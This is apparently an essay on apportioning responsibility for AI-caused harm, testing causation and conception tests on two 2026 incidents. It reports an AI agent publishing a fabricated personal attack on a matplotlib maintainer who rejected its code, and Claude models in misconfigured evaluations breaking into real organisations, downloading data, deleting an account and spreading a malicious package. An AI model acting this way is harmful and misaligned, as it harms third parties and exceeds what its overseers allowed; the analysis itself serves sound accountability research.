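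This measure describes influence rather than fault. A reviewer who approved payments by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%, while one who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have a share of 0% and might be very careless. The measure is more useful for judging a job than for judging the person doing it. If even an ideal reviewer would have a share below 20%, a company should not present the review as its main safeguard.

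For a single past decision, Douer and Meyer separate the person's share of the information from whether the person acted reasonably. Their worked example could describe a fraud alert at a bank where one in five of the payments under review is fraudulent. The system flags a payment, and the flag alone puts the chance of fraud at 72%. An employee has evidence that the customer is honest, which alone would put the chance at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, so she clears the payment, and it turns out to be fraudulent.

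The combined estimate is much closer to hers than to the system's, so the measure assigns her 79% of the responsibility for the information. Yet her decision was reasonable. She would have been right 92% of the time, which justifies the decision even when missing a fraud counts as twice as bad as stopping an honest payment. An employer who knew only that she had overruled a correct warning would probably have blamed her.

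### Tests for a draft verdict

Someone deciding the rental case could start by imagining a human assistant in the agent's place, with the same instruction and the same access to the payment account. If the woman would have to pay for the assistant's fraud but not for the agent's, the decision-maker should be able to give a reason beyond the fact that a computer committed the fraud. One good reason might be that the nine people could also have sued the assistant.

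The decision-maker could also rewrite the facts, first without the company and then with the agent described as a model plus other software. The woman's conduct is the same in every version, so the judgment of how careless she was should not change. Her percentage can fall when the company is added, because the company may have been careless too, but it should not fall just because the agent is described as having more parts.

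If the nearest person was supposed to catch the mistake, the investigator should find out what she could see, how long she had, whether she could stop the action and how many earlier warnings had been false. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* recommends asking whether the role demanded too much of her or gave her conflicting duties. The investigator could then plant a similar mistake and give several people with similar training the same screen and the same amount of time to find it. If most of them miss it, her failure is weak evidence of carelessness, and whoever relied on her review bears more of the responsibility. This applies even if she agreed in writing to answer for the work. This reasoning would not help the woman in the rental case, because she had all weekend to look and didn't.

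Knowing the outcome makes the danger seem more obvious than it was. To correct for this, someone who has not heard about the fraud could read the log up to Saturday afternoon, mixed in with logs from harmless weekends, and flag anything that looks wrong.

It also helps to wait. Video of Vasquez looking down was on television within days of the Tempe crash, but the NTSB's first account of the software failures came two months later. Anyone who divided the blame in the first week lacked most of the evidence against Uber.

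## Two incidents judged by all the tests

The rental case is invented, so its facts are complete. Two incidents from 2026 show how the same tests work on real evidence. In one, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, and the agent's operator later deleted the machine it ran on. In the other, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, still has the transcripts.

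### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to speed up some of matplotlib's code. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners, so Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent searched through his past contributions, published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and linked to the post from the closed submission. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post also presented invented details as fact.

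Most of this happened in public on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, and Willison (2026) described it on his blog the next day. The agent published its own summary, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which describes the research and then lists the post and the link under the heading "Counterattack".

The human's part is much less certain. The operator came forward anonymously about a week later, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. They call the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they did not order the attack or read the post before it appeared. After the agent told them about the angry reaction,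 they wrote only "you should act more professional".

One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which would be an admission. The denials before and after it suggest that the operator left out a "not", but outsiders cannot check this against the messages.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent's personality comes from a text file that both the operator and the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be "an asshole". The operator does not know when some of these lines appeared. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, they guess that the file changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

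Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. Some of his evidence comes from the agent's GitHub activity, which he found continued day and night for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have done all of that by hand, but the pattern does not rule out a single message from the operator prompting the attack.

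### Applying the tests to the attack

Publishing the post was the harmful step, since an unpublished draft would have hurt nobody. The operator set the goal and gave the agent a GitHub account and a website. The agent chose the means, wrote the attack and published it. If the operator's statement is true, nobody reviewed or approved the post. The operator should have reviewed it, having given the agent a public platform.

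The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* lists the agent itself as the deployer, which is understandable because the operator was unknown at first. But "unknown person" would have been a better entry, because it would have included the one human who certainly had a role.

The operator's known instructions did not contain a definite idea of attacking Shambaugh. "Don't stand down" describes an attitude, and the agent could have followed it lawfully in many ways, such as by defending its code in the discussion. Under the conception test, the agent therefore conceived the attack, or nobody did if AI systems are only tools. This answer does not depend on who wrote the personality file, although that does affect how careless the operator was. The answer would change if a human had directed the attack, but by Shambaugh's estimates the chance of that is at most 25%, and a civil claimant has to show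 that it is more than 50%.

The attack had several but-for causes. The agent could not have published it without the website and the freedom to post unsupervised. The lack of review was also a cause, because a careful reviewer would have seen that the draft attacked a named volunteer's character and would have stopped it. Shambaugh's rejection of the code was a cause too, but he was applying the project's policy and did nothing careless.

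It is harder to tell whether the personality file made a difference. An investigator could replay the rejection many times with the original file and with a milder one, and compare how often the agent attacked. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which of them wrote the post. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Without the saved state or the model's name, replays would reveal little.

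The same gap makes it very hard to bring a claim against the model's developer. It would be unfair to make every company whose model the operator used prove its innocence, because most of those models had nothing to do with the post. The operator chose to rotate the models and deleted the machine, so the missing record should count against the operator.

Yao divides this incident into stages. Delegating the work was joint planning. The agent moved towards drift when it turned criticism into a personal attack. It also published without confirmation, which raises the question of whether the software should have allowed that. Yao thinks the developer or deployer may be primarily liable if the software let an agent publish damaging claims without a review step. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

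Under Yao's own questions, it seems doubtful that the attack was drift. The operator wanted the agent's code accepted, a maintainer refused it, and the agent tried to shame him into changing his mind. The attack was therefore a means to the operator's goal, though an ugly one. The operator had also told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub. If the attack was joint planning, the main issue is the operator's control. The operator could read the blog, send the agent messages or switch it off at any time.

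The conclusion is the same if we imagine a human assistant in the agent's place. An employer who told an assistant to run a blog and added "you respond, dont ask me" would normally be liable for a defamatory post the assistant wrote as part of the job.

The attack led to a second falsehood when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. This would not have happened without the agent's post, but it is probably outside the scope of the operator's liability. Leaving an agent to blog unsupervised is careless because the agent may publish something harmful, and a reporter's failure to check quotations is a different risk. The site admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility within days. Shambaugh contrasts this with his own case, in which he had no way to find out who was running the agent.

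A defensible verdict would give the operator 70% to 100% of the responsibility, the developers of the agent software up to 30%, and Shambaugh none. The 70% figure applies if the agent added the combative lines itself, as OpenClaw's default file invites agents to do, and the software offered no sensible way to require approval before publication. If the operator wrote those lines and ignored a sensible approval setting, the developers should bear no responsibility.

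### Claude models in outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs. In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Another company, Irregular, had built the environments, and Anthropic attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

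Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, after a further search had turned up a fourth incident:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were nearly identical. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
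- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into unrelated organisations' systems nearby and stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so did not work. The model went on to break into an outside organisation's machine, and it tried to give up seven more times.

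The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, they might never have known there was anyone to hold responsible.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, mainly because, in their written reasoning, the models kept describing the targets as simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on that reasoning. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now faults the models for biased reasoning, which explained away signs that the targets were real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

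### Applying the tests to the Claude incidents

Anthropic had the most roles. It trained the models, wrote the prompts, ran the tests and left out the safeguards that its public models have. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional company name that matched a real website. Claude chose the outside targets and attacked them. Neither company checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened.

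Applying the conception test requires examining each part of the harmful act separately, as a patent court examines each claim. Unlike "make money", the instruction to Claude named a harmful kind of act, breaking into a computer. People at both companies had that idea, and it was innocent because they meant it for a sealed exercise. But nobody at either company thought of breaking into these particular organisations.

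In the Mythos 5 incident, a document inside the fictional environment suggested that a malicious package might work. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended this as the solution. If they did, a human conceived the method, and Claude's only contribution was to use it on the real internet.

The evidence on causation is unusually good. Anthropic restarted three of the incidents from chosen points, changed what the model had read, and counted how often it carried on. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated. This is hard to dispute, because a model in an isolated environment has no way to reach an outside company's systems.

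Other contributions are less clear. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn came in between, 45% with two turns in between and 40% with three. These percentages are also the excess fractions, because the model never stopped without the reminder. The missing reminder therefore passes the civil threshold of 50% if it would have come immediately before the action or with one turn in between, but fails with two or three turns in between.

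Anthropic thought in July that a limit in the original prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. The fading effect of the reminders is a reason to doubt that. But the replays started after Mythos 5 had already left its intended environment. A limit in the original prompt would have come much earlier and might have kept it from leaving.

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In replays, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. When researchers added a notice there saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, which gives an excess fraction of 67%. By that measure, the missing notice was more likely than not a cause of the intrusion. But a company has no duty to warn off stray AI agents, so it bears no responsibility for not posting one. Anthropic was responsible for writing the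 prompt, and a firm instruction in it reduced the rate to zero.

The missing safeguards were also a cause. Anthropic found that the filters on a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Removing such filters is standard in these tests because they aim to measure what a model can do. This is reasonable in a sealed environment, so whether it was careless here depends on how well anyone had checked that the environment was sealed.

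Giving the models a way to give up might have helped most for the least effort. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where its target disappeared, and told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns. In the fourth incident, the model had a command for ending the task, but the command was broken. Anthropic has not replayed that incident, but a working command would very probably have ended the run early.

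Mythos 5's training is also a likely cause. In a simulated version of the test, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which gives an excess fraction of about 63%. However, the legal comparison is with what a careful developer would have done at the time, and the newer models may reflect techniques that Anthropic did not yet have. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in Mythos 5's training and did not find one.

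It is easier to decide who answers for Claude's part than for that of Shambaugh's attacker. Anthropic was both developer and operator, so every category in Yao's framework leads to it. Suppose a jury wants to assign 40% to Claude, 35% to Anthropic and 25% to Irregular. Splitting Claude's share between the two companies in proportion to their own shares would leave Anthropic with 58% and Irregular with 42%. It seems fairer to give all of Claude's share to Anthropic, for a total of 75%, because Irregular had no part in training the model.

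Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise to put things right, and it does not settle what Irregular might owe. A defensible split would assign 50% to 90% of the responsibility to Anthropic and 10% to 50% to Irregular. Irregular's share should be higher for the attack on the company with the matching name, and lower for the fourth incident, where the broken command was in Anthropic's own software. A court might assign up to 10% to an organisation that protected its systems with weak passwords.

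### Where the tests disagree

| Question | Attack on Shambaugh | Claude incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The operator | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Who chose the means? | The agent | Claude |
| Who granted access? | The operator | Irregular and Anthropic, by mistake |
| Who carried out the harmful step? | The agent | Claude |
| Who should have reviewed it? | The operator | Anthropic and Irregular |
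| Who conceived it? | The agent, or nobody | People at both companies for the simulated break-in; Claude, or nobody, for the real ones |
| What were the factual causes? | Unsupervised publishing, the missing review, Shambaugh's refusal; perhaps the personality file | The open connection and missing safeguards; probably the model's training and, in some runs, the lack of clear limits or a way to give up |
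| Who can answer for the AI's part? | The operator; Yao might choose the developer | Anthropic |
| What shares are defensible? | Operator 70–100%, software developers 0–30% | Anthropic 50–90%, Irregular 10–50%, affected organisations 0–10% |

The humans in both incidents helped cause the harm, according to the causation test, even though the conception test indicates that they didn't plan it. Both can be true because people can be careless about harms they never thought of. Compensation should depend on causation and carelessness. The conception test is useful for judging whether someone intended the harm. Unless new evidence turns up, nobody should treat the operator as someone who set out to smear Shambaugh, or Anthropic as a company that ordered a break-in.

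The causation test also identifies Shambaugh, who closed the request, and the real company, which did not post a notice. A list of duties would leave them out. Both made a difference to the outcome, but neither was at fault.

The role list and the conception test mostly agree about Shambaugh's case but give different results for Mythos 5. The list has a single row for the means, with Claude in it, whereas the conception test can separate the method, which a test designer may have thought of, from the choice to use it on the real internet. The list correctly identifies who made the final choice, but on its own it would omit a possible human contribution.

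Anthropic's two reports appear to disagree about whether the environment or the model was at fault. The harm depended on both, since an isolated model would have harmed nobody and a more cautious one would probably have stopped. In July, Anthropic emphasised the open connection because it accepted the models' stated beliefs. In September, it gave more weight to how the models behaved when researchers changed the evidence.

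### If the operator had read the post

Suppose the operator had read the attack on Shambaugh before it appeared and let it go ahead. The agent would still have conceived it, because recognising someone else's idea doesn't count as conceiving it, but almost everything else would change. The operator would be listed in the rows for review and approval, which are now empty, and would have knowingly published an attack on a named person instead of carelessly allowing one.

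The developers' position would improve as well. The main complaint against the software is that it let an agent publish without asking anyone. If the operator had seen the text and approved it, a mandatory confirmation step would have made no difference. The operator's share of responsibility should then be 90% to 100%, with any remainder allowing for the possibility that the software had, for example, shown only part of the text. Under Yao's framework too, a user who knowingly approves the means is liable.

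The truth may lie between the two versions. The operator learned of the post at some point, because the agent reported the reaction to it, but kept the agent running for six days after publication. The post stayed online after the agent apologised. Someone who discovers a harmful publication on a website they control and leaves it there has less excuse each day, so the operator is more responsible for the later harm than for the harm in the first few hours.

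### If the test environment had been isolated

If the connection had been closed, no outside organisation would have lost anything, so there would be no damages to divide and no harm to apply the causation test to.

Claude's conduct might have been just as bad in a sealed environment. Mythos 5 still took severely harmful actions in most runs of the later simulation, where nothing it did could reach a real system. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious, and a sealed environment might have hidden it for longer, because attacking an imaginary company is the assigned task in these exercises. A court has no reason to care whether the problem stays hidden, but a developer does, because the same model might later work in an unsealed environment.

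A separate incident suggests that isolation is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Because the access was deliberate, an investigator could not blame a misconfigured connection and would look more closely at the decision to connect the model and at how Anthropic had trained it.

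### What the records leave undecided

In Shambaugh's case, the missing records are the main problem. Nobody can establish whether the operator sent a decisive message, who wrote the combative lines or which model produced the attack. The operator's statement is the only source for most of what is known about the human's role, and its author is anonymous and had a reason to play down their part.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had read its post before his. He does not report losing a job or money. Calling someone insecure is an opinion, and US law generally does not treat an opinion as defamation unless it implies a false fact. A court would have to identify the invented details and decide whether they damaged his reputation.

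The record of what the models did in the Claude incidents is nearly complete, but it does not settle what they believed. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity found signs that Mythos 5 believed the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic describes this evidence as weak because the tools sometimes produce false explanations. The model's beliefs would matter a great deal if Claude were on trial, but they matter less for dividing damages between two companies, since both could have closed the connection whatever the model believed.

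It is also unclear how much credit the research model deserves for stopping. In July, Anthropic presented the stop as an encouraging contrast with the older models. When Anthropic later replayed the final stage, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic does not know whether the model would have stopped a little later in many of the other replays or carried on indefinitely.

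The largest gap in the evidence concerns the two companies. Both published accounts come from Anthropic, while Irregular was conducting its own investigation and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had agreed to conduct another. Irregular's share of responsibility should be near 50% if it assured Anthropic that the environments were sealed, but closer to 10% if it explained that they were connected and Anthropic misunderstood.
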